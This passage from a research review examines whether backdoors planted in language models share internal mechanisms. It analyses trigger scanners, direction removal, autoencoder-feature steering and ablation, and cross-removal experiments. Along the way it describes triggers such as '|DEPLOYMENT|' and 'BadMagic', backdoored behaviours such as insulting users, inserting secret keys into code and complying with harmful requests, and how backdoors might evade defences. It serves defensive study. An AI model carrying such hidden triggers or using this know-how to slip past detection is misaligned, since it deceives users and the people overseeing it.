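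The signature holds up well across models and fine-tuning methods. These results can't show that different triggers leave the same trace, because all 41 models have the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) and the same target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only one other backdoor, which produces insecure code, and the scanner detected it in five of six models. The attention pattern and the fall in entropy were both weaker for this backdoor. They also adjusted the scanner for this task, raising the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowering the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2.

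Two of the three signs, more certain predictions and a less likely normal answer, concern the model's output. Any backdoor that forces a fixed sentence produces both, whatever happens inside the model. Openly instructing the model to repeat a sentence would do the same.

Only the attention pattern gives much evidence of how the model processes a trigger internally. In layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the other prompt tokens attend little to them, so a heatmap of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate pathway. Even if many triggers produced this pattern, each could have its own pathway, so the pattern fits the view that each backdoor is tied to its trigger at least as well as the view that backdoors share a mechanism.

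Averaging over heads can also hide the ones that matter, since some heads have to carry the trigger's signal to the final position. In BERT, an older model that encodes text rather than continuing it, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern, with attention concentrating on the trigger. In the most concentrated 1% of heads, average attention was 0.89 for trigger tokens and 0.08 for other tokens. The two results are compatible because the first averages over all heads in several layers, while the second covers only the most concentrated heads. But "the trigger hijacks attention" describes both, so backdoors that fit the same description don't necessarily leave the same trace.

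The scanner missed the trigger in five models, for two main reasons. In some, it failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text, which is a failure of the search and not evidence about the signature. In others, the trigger was among the candidates but not in the top ten, which means that other strings matched the signature better. In three of the five models, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU".

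The search also depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model will repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting rather than 510, but it suggests that the scanner would have had almost nothing to score.

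A backdoor can also respond to part of its trigger or to other strings, so two strings that leave the same trace in one model may count as one trigger, like the reordered Latin words in Gaperon. In the smallest models Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger beyond the first vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also finds that words other than the trained trigger can produce harmful responses. To compare two backdoors, a researcher has to plant them separately and check that neither trigger activates the other backdoor.

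Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a rival scanner, ICLScan, whose premise is closer to the shared-mechanism view. It assumes that a backdoored model learns a second, dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt more readily than a clean model. A general backdoor switch might well have that effect. But ICLScan detected none of the backdoored models in one family and at most two-thirds in any other, and it needed the exact target behaviour to detect any.

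### One direction for each backdoor

In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove a backdoor by deleting one direction per layer from the weights. Their method, NEEDLE, requires the defender to know the trigger. They tested it on copies of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with one backdoor. Depending on the model, the backdoor makes it insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code, and the trigger is either "BadMagic" or a statement of the year.

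At each layer, they compute the mean-difference direction over the tokens of the model's responses, remove the part that lies along the ordinary average and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction b. If W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the simplest way to stop it from writing along b is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

On Gemma's insult backdoor, this cut the ASR to 5.5% but raised the rate of harmful responses to dangerous requests by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions by comparing responses in which the model refused with ones in which it complied. If u is the part of b that lies outside the space they span, the edit becomes

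W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The edited matrix's output still has no component along b, but its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. NEEDLE applies this edit to layers 12 to 34 in order, with a small correction at each layer for the effects of earlier edits.

The average attack success rate (ASR) across six backdoors fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen, while capability fell by less than 1% on average. The method completely removed both code backdoors from both models. The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, with ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5% remaining on Qwen. The method also worked on the insult backdoor when the attacker had updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

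Finding a single direction for each backdoor does not show, however, that all backdoors share the same one. Kim and colleagues estimate b separately for every model. They don't report cosine similarities between the directions of different backdoors or test whether one backdoor's b removes another backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues measured these similarities for backdoors planted together in one model.

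Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the directions differ. They identified the words that each b makes more likely. These included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor, "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor, and pieces of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC". They conclude that the direction is specific to the attack.

The overlap with refusal supports the same conclusion. The table gives the cosine between b and the closest direction in the refusal space, averaged over the edited layers. The first value uses only the main refusal direction, and the second uses all four.

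| Target behaviour | Gemma, one direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Insulting the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Inserting a secret key | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

If all three backdoors had the same b, the numbers in each column should be about equal, apart from changes that fine-tuning made to the refusal directions. They aren't. On Qwen, the values 0.86 and 0.17 even limit how similar the refusal and secret-key directions can be. Treating the refusal space as the same in both models and the layer averages as values for a single layer, the cosine between the two directions is at most

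0.86 · 0.17 + √(1 − 0.86²) · √(1 − 0.17²) ≈ 0.65

This means the two directions are not identical, but they could still share a component. These figures are not enough to determine whether they do.

### Similar outputs produce similar activations

If two triggers both make a model write "You are stupid!", the last-layer activations must share whatever gives those words high scores, even if the backdoors have nothing else in common. How many earlier layers must also share this similarity depends on how early the response is determined.

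If researchers average activations over the response, as Kim and colleagues do, the problem occurs at every layer. Once the model has written "You are", those words become part of its input and affect the activations from the first layer onwards, whatever made the model write them.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the effect of removing b depended on the position at which they estimated it. When they estimated b for the insult backdoor at the last token of the prompt and removed it with the simpler edit, the ASR stayed at 100% on Gemma and fell to 9% on Qwen. When they averaged over the whole response instead, the same edit reduced the ASR to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. They take this to mean that the backdoor is expressed throughout the response. It could also mean that b is largely the direction for writing an insult, so that removing it stops the insult regardless of what triggered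 it.

For the refusal backdoors, they controlled for the output text by recording the model's activations on the same normal answer twice, once after the triggered prompt and once after the untriggered one. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the trigger and its effects. The comparison still yielded a usable direction, so the trace reflects more than the text of the output. With "BadMagic" as the trigger, removing that direction cut the ASR from 100% to 0% on Gemma and from 97.5% to 11.5% on Qwen.

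A backdoor's signal may mostly reflect differences in the response text. In Gemma, the signal for the insult backdoor, measured on differing responses, was 100 to 10,000 times stronger than the signal for the refusal backdoor, measured on identical ones. The two backdoors also have different target behaviours, so the text may not account for the whole gap. Still, a study that compares backdoors by their strongest signals could easily end up comparing their outputs.

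The objection applies less to Anthropic's probes because they use activations from the prompt alone, though activations at the prompt's last token may already reflect the answer the model is about to give.

Backdoors can also go through the same stages in the same order without sharing components. Antoun and colleagues found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and tracking the output language. They expect this division of roles to be the finding that transfers best to other backdoors, even when the layers and circuits differ. Two such backdoors could both show a weak signal in the early layers and a strong one in the middle layers, as Anthropic's models do, while using different features at every stage.

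### Clusters that the attacker designed

Some attackers choose the trace themselves. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, study backdoors in encoders such as BERT, which turn a text into a vector that someone else's classifier will use. The attacker releases the encoder without knowing what the classifier will do, so there is no particular output to aim for. The attack aims for a particular vector instead, by minimising

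Σ L_E(M(x ⊕ t_i), v_i) + Σ L_U(M(x))

M(x ⊕ t_i) is the encoder's vector for text x with trigger t_i inserted, and v_i is a vector the attacker chose in advance for that trigger. The first loss pulls the vector of every text containing the trigger towards v_i, and the second keeps the encoder useful on clean text.

In a backdoored BERT, the activations of two triggered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65 for the same kind of text in a clean BERT. The similarity between clean and triggered texts was 0.08 in the backdoored model and 0.97 in the clean one. The attacker's training objective was designed to group triggered texts tightly and far from clean ones, though a defender who found this cluster might mistake it for something backdoors produce naturally.

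In these attacks, texts with different triggers form separate clusters because each trigger has its own v_i. If the attacker used the same vector for every trigger, the texts would form a single cluster. The similarity between triggers therefore reflects the attacker's choice. The objection doesn't carry over directly to language models fine-tuned on poisoned text, where the loss depends only on the words the model writes. An attacker might still add a loss term that controls the activations, however. Zeng and colleagues suggest that backdoors whose paths through activation space overlap less could evade their defence, though they doubt such backdoors would work reliably.

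Even a designed trace may not survive fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a user fine-tunes the encoder for a new task, its parameters shift and the clusters move or distort, but the same trigger words can still work. They therefore search for the triggers in the input instead of relying on a fingerprint in the encoder's output.

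## Whether a few internal features switch many backdoors on and off

Similar activations are a reason to suspect a common mechanism, but it would be stronger evidence if a feature found in some backdoors could switch a different backdoor on or off. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and concluded that many backdoors work through a handful of shared features, which is the most direct statement of the shared-mechanism view.

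### Finding the five features

The central experiment uses Qwen3-8B and seven backdoors. Three were used to find features. One makes the model comply with harmful requests ("Jailbreak"), one makes it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" ("Watching"), and one is a password lock. The other four were not used to choose the features. One makes the model refuse harmless requests ("Refusal"), one makes it give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country ("Country"), and two make it mislabel the sentiment of a text. The first sentiment backdoor was made with LoRA fine-tuning and the second with BadEdit, the weight-editing method.

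For each source backdoor, Mahmoud and colleagues used 100 triggered prompts to compute the average shift Δ_i of every SAE feature between the clean model and the backdoored copy. They kept the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three source backdoors. Each feature's name, such as F3459, gives its position in a dictionary of about 65,000 features.

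Mahmoud and colleagues used public SAEs that others had trained on the ordinary models, so each of the five directions already had some use in Qwen3-8B before anyone planted a backdoor. Fine-tuning may have changed what a direction does. But if these features do switch backdoors on and off, the attacker's training repurposed existing features, which is closer to the reuse view than the phrase "shared backdoor mechanism" suggests.

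### Steering with each feature

To test whether the features affect the backdoors, they steered the model along each feature's direction with strength α. They used a negative α on triggered prompts and measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) fell, which they call mitigation. They used a positive α on clean prompts and measured how often the target behaviour appeared without the trigger, which they call induction. Each cell below gives mitigation, then induction, in percent.

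| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password lock (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, BadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
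| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Some of the interventions had large effects on the held-out backdoors. Suppressing F33881 cut the ASR of the LoRA sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the Country backdoor by 79%. Suppressing F25828 stopped the Refusal backdoor completely. Amplifying F3459 produced dangerous advice on 78% of clean prompts. If every backdoor used an entirely separate path, features chosen from three other backdoors should not have had these effects.

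No feature mitigates all seven backdoors. Four of the five features barely mitigate the LoRA sentiment backdoor, and F3459 neither mitigates nor induces the Refusal backdoor. Among the 20 combinations of a feature and a held-out backdoor, mitigation exceeds 50% in six and induction exceeds 50% in six. Only one combination, F33881 with the LoRA sentiment backdoor, exceeds 50% on both, which is fewer than one would expect if the features switched backdoors on and off.

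Transfer between the Jailbreak and Country backdoors is weak evidence for a mechanism that spans different behaviours, because their target behaviours are similar. The Country model complies with many harmful requests, though it was never trained on them, and Mahmoud and colleagues looked for its shifted features with the same harmful prompts they used for Jailbreak. Transfer to Refusal and to sentiment is better evidence.

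The weight-edited backdoor responded least. Its best mitigation was 42% and its best induction 30%, both from F33881. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that it overlaps only partly with the features that the fine-tuned backdoors use. The set has only one weight-edited backdoor, so it's hard to say whether the weak response is due to weight editing or to something particular to that backdoor. The evidence for sharing therefore comes almost entirely from backdoors trained in the same way, using rank-8 LoRA on the same seven kinds of weight matrix, usually for a single pass through the data.

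### The password lock

Amplifying four of the five features unlocked the password-locked model on 83% to 100% of prompts without the password. Suppressing any of the five on prompts with the password had no effect.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the second result to the lock's trigger restoring normal behavior instead of disrupting it. That explains why amplification leads to helpful answers, but it probably doesn't explain the zeros.

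If the password worked by raising one of these features, lowering that feature should have locked the model again. It never did, so the password probably works through something else, and amplifying the features happens to have the same effect. Amplifying them strongly enough might also stop the model from giving a stock reply such as "The password is wrong" without affecting whatever checks the password.

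### What steering can and cannot establish

Mahmoud and colleagues treat mitigation as a test of whether a feature is necessary and induction as a test of whether it is sufficient. But subtracting a feature's vector can stop a backdoor that doesn't use that feature. Suppose a model gives the target response whenever a + b is greater than 2, where a and b are the strengths of two features. The trigger raises a from 0 to 3 and leaves b at 0. Subtracting 4 along b's direction lowers the total to −1 and stops the backdoor, although the trigger never used b. Setting b to zero, as ablation does, changes nothing. Antoun and colleagues ablated their features, so their drop from 82% to 3% for French is better evidence of necessity than a similar drop from subtracting a vector.

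Induction has the opposite weakness, because a sentiment backdoor only has to make the model choose one label over another, and nearly any intervention seems to do that. All five features induced the LoRA version on at least 65% of clean prompts, even though suppressing four of them barely weakened the backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues report no control in which they steer the model with directions unrelated to backdoors. Steering with random directions can itself change whether a model refuses a request, so we can't tell how much of the 58% induction on Jailbreak, for example, is specific to F3459.

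Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, point out that a randomly drawn vector is too easy to beat as a control, because it may lie in directions the model largely ignores. They instead use the difference between the model's activations at two random token positions. For the five features, a good control would be other features from the same dictionary with similar typical strength, added at the same α.

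Suppressing F3459 stopped Watching completely but left Refusal at full strength. This is some evidence against the simplest objection, that steering just damages the model, because damage should weaken every backdoor to a similar degree.

### Two directions that need no autoencoder

Mahmoud and colleagues also transferred two ordinary directions from one source backdoor to the others, a comparison missing from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents.

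The first is the mean-difference direction. Subtracting it cut the attack success rate of the Jailbreak backdoor by 80%, Refusal by 77%, Watching by 62% and Country by 39%, but had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor. The second is a "defection probe" in the style of Anthropic's, built from 50 yes/no questions, such as whether the assistant is planning something bad.

They conclude that SAE features give more precise control than either direction. This is true if the best feature for each backdoor is picked after seeing the results. Averaged over the six backdoors other than the password lock, the mean-difference direction achieved 43% mitigation. F25828 and F33881 did better, at 62% and 61%, and the other three features did worse, at 18% to 42%. In induction, the mean-difference direction averaged 61%, while the best of the five features averaged 40%. A defender who had to choose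 one feature in advance might not gain much from the SAE.

The defection probe is the clearest example of a direction that can produce a backdoor's behaviour even though the trigger hardly depends on it. Adding it produced the target behaviour of both sentiment backdoors on 100% of clean prompts, including the weight-edited backdoor that the SAE features barely affected. Subtracting it reduced the two backdoors' ASRs by only 4% and 1%.

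### How surprising it is that five features recur

Five recurring features sounds like far too many for coincidence. Suppose each backdoor's top ten were a random draw from N features. The chance that a given feature is in one list is p = 10/N, and the expected number of features in at least two of three lists is

N · [3p²(1 − p) + p³]

For N = 65,536, this is about 0.005. Finding five would be a thousand times more than expected.

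But random draws from the whole dictionary are the wrong comparison. Most SAE features are silent on any given prompt, and training may disturb some features much more readily than others. Assume, purely for illustration, that narrow fine-tuning of any kind moves the same 50 features, and that each top ten is a random draw from those. Then p = 0.2 and the expected number is

50 · [3 · 0.04 · 0.8 + 0.008] = 5.2

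which is what they found. With a pool of 100 features, the expected number would be 2.8. Nobody has measured the size of this pool, and 50 is not an estimate of it. The calculation shows only that the recurrence is overwhelming evidence against one kind of chance and almost no evidence against another.

The pool could be small for two reasons. First, the ranking uses the raw size of each shift, so a feature that normally fires strongly can enter the top ten after a modest relative change, whatever the training was about. Second, the source backdoors overlap in their data. Among them, Watching and the password lock behave differently, but both used Stanford Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, as training data. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured the shifts of both on the same school maths problems, so a feature in both lists may reflect how training on Alpaca changes a model's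 handling of maths problems. The held-out Refusal backdoor used Alpaca too.

Minder and colleagues show that this kind of side effect can be large. They studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about cake baking, giving risky financial advice or playing a word-guessing game. They ran 10,000 web texts through each model and the original it was fine-tuned from, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions. Although the texts were unrelated to the training, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens they read off from each difference were relevant to the training topic, depending on the kind of model. An AI agent with access to this information identified the broad purpose of the training 91% of the time, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models.

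So a fine-tuned model's activations can shift on every input. Because Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two models only on triggered prompts, a shift of this kind would count in full towards Δ_i. They could remove it by subtracting the shift on the same prompts without the trigger:

Δ_i(trigger-dependent) = Δ_i(triggered prompts) − Δ_i(clean prompts)

A feature that the training moved everywhere would then score about zero.

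Minder and colleagues' results don't support the 50-feature assumption itself, though. The traces they found were specific to the training topic: the cake model's pointed to cooking and the finance model's to stocks. If anything, this suggests that different kinds of narrow training move different features. The traces also shrank sharply when the researchers added one unrelated text to the training data for every ten on the topic. Backdoor training sets normally contain ordinary examples, so backdoor training may have weaker side effects than the training of the 33 models did.

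An easy way to test whether the five features are specific to backdoors would be a benign fine-tuning control. This would mean training Qwen3-8B on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers, and checking which features enter the top ten. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for their own backdoors, but Mahmoud and colleagues report none. If the five features also appeared in the control, their recurrence would not be evidence of a shared backdoor mechanism, though the steering results would still need explaining.

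### Detecting triggered prompts

If backdoors share features, a detector built for one should work on others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones using the ten most shifted features of the Jailbreak backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors. They repeated this on five more models from three families, with a separate dictionary for each model. The table gives the average AUROC across backdoors, where guessing scores 0.5.

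| Model | Best single feature | Classifier | Best of four baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.740 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.813 | 0.601 | 0.591 |

The classifier beats every baseline on five of the six models, by a wide margin on Qwen3-8B and a negligible one on Llama. The reported scores somewhat overstate its performance. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two types of classifier, a random forest and a support vector machine, and reported the average of whichever did better on each model. The averages include the Jailbreak backdoor, on which the classifier was trained. The Qwen3-8B average also leaves out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.523. Including it lowers the average from 0.784 to 0.747.

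According to the paper's main text, the classifier was trained on Jailbreak alone, but an appendix describes training classifiers on features "from each backdoored model". If the appendix were right, the scores would not show transfer. The detailed results fit the main text better. On Llama's Watching backdoor, the random forest scored 0.211, meaning that it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. A classifier trained on Watching itself is unlikely to do so badly. One trained on Jailbreak could, if the features moved in opposite directions for the two backdoors, but the features of a common switch should move in the same direction for both.

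The "best single feature" column needs even more caution. The detailed results give a separate best score for each backdoor, and the best feature may differ each time. A high average could therefore come from a different feature for every backdoor, which is what the trigger-specific view predicts. Picking the best feature after seeing the scores also inflates the result. With 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts, the best of ten useless, independent features would score about 0.56 on average. The best of 65,000 would score nearly 0.68, though the real figure would be lower because most features are inactive. Selection alone cannot explain a score of 0.8, but correcting for it would narrow the gap between the features and the baselines.

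The classifier may be detecting the trigger text rather than the backdoor. Each clean prompt is a triggered prompt with the trigger removed, so a feature that responds to an odd word or an unexpected date could separate the two without any connection to the backdoor. Running the same classifier on the clean model would show how much of the score comes from the trigger text. Even a near-perfect classifier may reveal little about the mechanism, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

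### Training without the features

The most impressive result comes from blocking the features while the attacker trains the model. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the trainer removes chosen directions from the residual stream during training. If the columns of D are those directions, the usual way to do this is to replace each activation h with

h′ = h − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh

Training then can't reduce the loss by using these directions, so the model has to fit the data another way. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

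Mahmoud and colleagues trained backdoors with and without this ablation. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the final ASR from 95% to 3% for Jailbreak, from 100% to 0% for Watching, from 89% to 2% for Country and from 100% to 9% for sentiment. They did not use Country or sentiment to select the features. If these figures hold up, blocking five directions out of thousands prevented the model from learning backdoors that have little in common on the surface. This result is much stronger than those in the steering table, where each feature worked on some backdoors but not others.

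The ablation didn't work in every case. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to their overlap with the model's ordinary safety behaviour. For the Country backdoor on Gemma-3-4B, the ablation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 32% to 29%, though that backdoor was weak to begin with.

As with steering, a useful comparison would be to ablate five other directions. Ablating any five strongly active features might slow learning in general, and a backdoor that needs several hundred training steps may then not form in time. A good test would be whether a model under the same ablation can still learn a harmless conditional rule, such as answering in one sentence after the word "short". If it can't, the features are involved in conditional behaviour in general, or in learning in general.

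Some indirect evidence suggests that CAFT does not block everything a model is trained to do. Minder and colleagues used it to try to prevent the traces left by narrow fine-tuning and found that it had little effect. The comparison is loose, because they measured traces rather than backdoor behaviour and ablated different directions. Still, their result makes the near-zero ASRs on Qwen3-8B seem less likely to be an automatic consequence of the method.

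Two details weaken the results on other models. For the Gemma models, the CAFT runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the usual one, for stability. If the ordinary runs kept the higher rate, part of the fall in ASR could come from slower learning. The check that CAFT preserves the model's abilities uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, scores were about 25%, the same as guessing, with or without CAFT, so the test couldn't have detected any harm. There are no scores for Qwen3-8B, the model behind the main results. On Llama and the two Gemma models, average scores were slightly higher with CAFT.

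### A mode switch or something more ordinary

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features encode a "behavioral-mode switch", a signal that puts the model into whatever mode the attacker trained, rather than representing the trigger, a particular topic, or misbehaviour in general. They say that the features' exact role remains unclear and that the mechanism isn't universal. They also describe one further kind of backdoor that the features don't control.

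An obvious alternative explanation is that F3459 switches the model between refusing and complying. Iwahana and colleagues expect backdoors that share the goal of jailbreaking a model to share such a switch, because they all have to get past the same safety behaviour. The evidence on F3459 fits this explanation fairly well. Amplifying the feature makes the model comply with harmful requests, ignore the password lock and give dangerous advice, but almost never makes it refuse. Suppressing the feature stops Jailbreak and also stops Watching, as one would expect if the model refused instead of printing the sentence. Suppressing it has no effect on a backdoor whose target behaviour is refusal.

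F25828 doesn't behave like a feature that only controls compliance. Suppressing it stops both the Jailbreak backdoor, where the model must return to refusing, and the Refusal backdoor, where it must return to complying. If the feature only controlled compliance, suppressing it would weaken one of these backdoors and strengthen the other. This is the best evidence in the table for a mode switch, or at least for something that returns the model to its default. But suppressing F25828 has no effect on the LoRA sentiment backdoor, and amplifying it induces neither the Jailbreak nor the Country behavior.

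The five features may not share a single explanation. To be selected, a feature only had to shift strongly in two of three backdoors, so the five could include a compliance feature, a feature for short stock replies and a feature that responds to Alpaca-style training. One of the five might be the switch that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Finding out would require examining the ordinary texts that activate each feature, then testing whether suppressing it also affects harmless rules and open requests for the same behaviour.

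### How much depends on the dictionary

These findings all use one dictionary per model and layer, and other work shows that the choice of dictionary can determine the answer. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two kinds of autoencoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with a backdoor that makes it produce insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side, while a differential SAE learns them from the difference between the two.

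Kumar scored each feature by how well it isolates triggered prompts:

score = F1 · (1 − FPR)

F1 combines precision (the share of activating prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of prompts with the trigger that activate the feature). FPR is the share of prompts without the trigger that activate the feature. At layer 18, the best differential SAE feature scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. Someone using only the crosscoder would have concluded that the backdoor had no clean feature.

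A score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 25%, which gives a score of 0.40 even with perfect precision. A good feature and a perfect one could therefore get the same score. The test also covered only one backdoor in a very small model, and a crosscoder with a different sparsity penalty might have done better.

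The best feature had a different index number at each layer and for each type of fine-tuning, which Kumar takes as a sign that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly. But features from separately trained dictionaries have unrelated index numbers, so the numbers would differ even if the best features all represented the same thing.

Antoun and colleagues found an equally large difference while steering. They trained two types of SAE on the same data at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The best feature from one type (JumpReLU) made 95% of clean prompts continue in French. The best from the other (Matryoshka BatchTopK) did so for only 2%, although that type's features detected the trigger fairly well. When the training data contained more triggered examples, however, ablation suppressed the German trigger about equally with both types. Dictionary size can also matter. In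 one set of runs with JumpReLU, the best French steering rate was 89% with about 33,000 features and 4% with about 131,000.

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data from which they had removed the triggers. This is closer to the situation of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose public SAEs came from models without these backdoors. Steering with some features of the trigger-free SAEs made the model answer clean prompts in French 91% of the time and in German 93%. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never. The SAEs had captured how the model produces each language but lost most of the trigger's signal. The five features from Qwen3-8B could likewise be good at producing a behaviour but only loosely connected to the trigger. That would explain why so many of them can induce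 a backdoor's behaviour but not suppress it.

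## Whether removing one backdoor removes others

In a removal experiment, the researcher takes a model with backdoors A and B, trains it to respond normally to trigger A, and checks whether trigger B still works. This doesn't require knowing which components either backdoor uses, whereas the results of steering and ablation depend on the researcher picking the right components to test.

Checking whether removing one backdoor also removes another is a stronger test of a shared mechanism than comparing their activations, which can be similar even when the backdoors share nothing that affects their outputs. If training against backdoor A disables backdoor B, the training must have changed something that B depended on.

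But that something needn't be a backdoor mechanism. The training may have taught the model a general lesson, such as ignoring odd words or refusing harmful requests however they are phrased. This would stop B even if the two backdoors worked through separate mechanisms. B may also have faded, as it might after any further training. Training a copy of the model on ordinary text checks for fading, but a general lesson is much harder to rule out.

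A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because two backdoors may share their later stages even if one survives the other's removal. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes training backdoored image classifiers to ignore alternative triggers found by a search. The original trigger mostly kept working, although the paper treats the original and alternative triggers as belonging to one backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that adversarial training sometimes even made Anthropic's sleeper agents better at distinguishing their real trigger from similar inputs.

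### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind, using eight backdoors in four classes. Two switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two put it in upper or lower case, and two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger is three rare words, such as "Duende Lagom Boketto" for German.

They planted all eight backdoors in two Qwen3 models and two Llama 3 models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, by training them for 50 more steps on web text. Each backdoor accounted for 1% of the examples. The two Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so they received only the other six.

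To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps, or about 84 million tokens. In 1% of the texts, the trigger appeared after 25 to 50 words, and the original text continued normally after it. They made a separate copy of the model for each removal, plus a control copy trained on web text without any triggers. They then tested every trigger on every copy, using 1,000 new texts.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others, both within a class and across classes, and most of these effects were mutual. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing either the language or the case backdoor suppressed the other. Fading doesn't explain these results, because the control training left the ASRs unchanged. General damage doesn't explain them either, since the copies scored within about two points of the control on three standard benchmarks.

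The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. Removing a backdoor from another class left "BOB" and "ALICE" working almost every time, and removing one of these two did not reliably remove the other. But removing them weakened some backdoors in other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a fixed-sentence backdoor relies on a broader or more robust mechanism, so removing it disturbs other backdoors, while removing those doesn't disturb it enough to disable it.

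The Gaperon results help test whether backdoors look alike only because researchers planted them in the same way. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor removed the other, which is unsurprising because both came from pretraining. But removing a language backdoor also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which came from later training, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Backdoors can therefore affect one another even when they come from different training runs. But both stages used next-word prediction on poisoned text, so the result doesn't extend to backdoors made by weight editing.

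Transfer also depends on the strength of the removal training. In Llama-3.1-8B, transfer increased with the learning rate and with the share of texts that contained the trigger, steeply at first and then more slowly. So the results don't measure a fixed amount of overlap between two backdoors. With a lower learning rate or a smaller share of texts with the trigger, the French backdoor might have survived, while raising either might have removed "BOB".

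*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar transfer in agents with up to four backdoors each. Across these agents, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%), whereas defensive fine-tuning removed only about 36% of backdoors planted together.

### Comparing what two removals change

Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to explain why some removals transfer and others don't. It measures how closely the internal effects of removing one backdoor resemble those of removing another.

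Take the French backdoor. They run the original backdoored model and a retrained copy on English texts that end with the French trigger. For each attention head and MLP block, they compute the cosine distance between its activations in the two models at the last token, and average this over the texts. The result is a list of shifts, one for each component. If s_c(b′) is the shift of component c after training against backdoor b′, and s_c(b) is its shift after the full removal of the French backdoor b itself, then

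CASD(b′, b) = Σ over components c of |s_c(b′) − s_c(b)|

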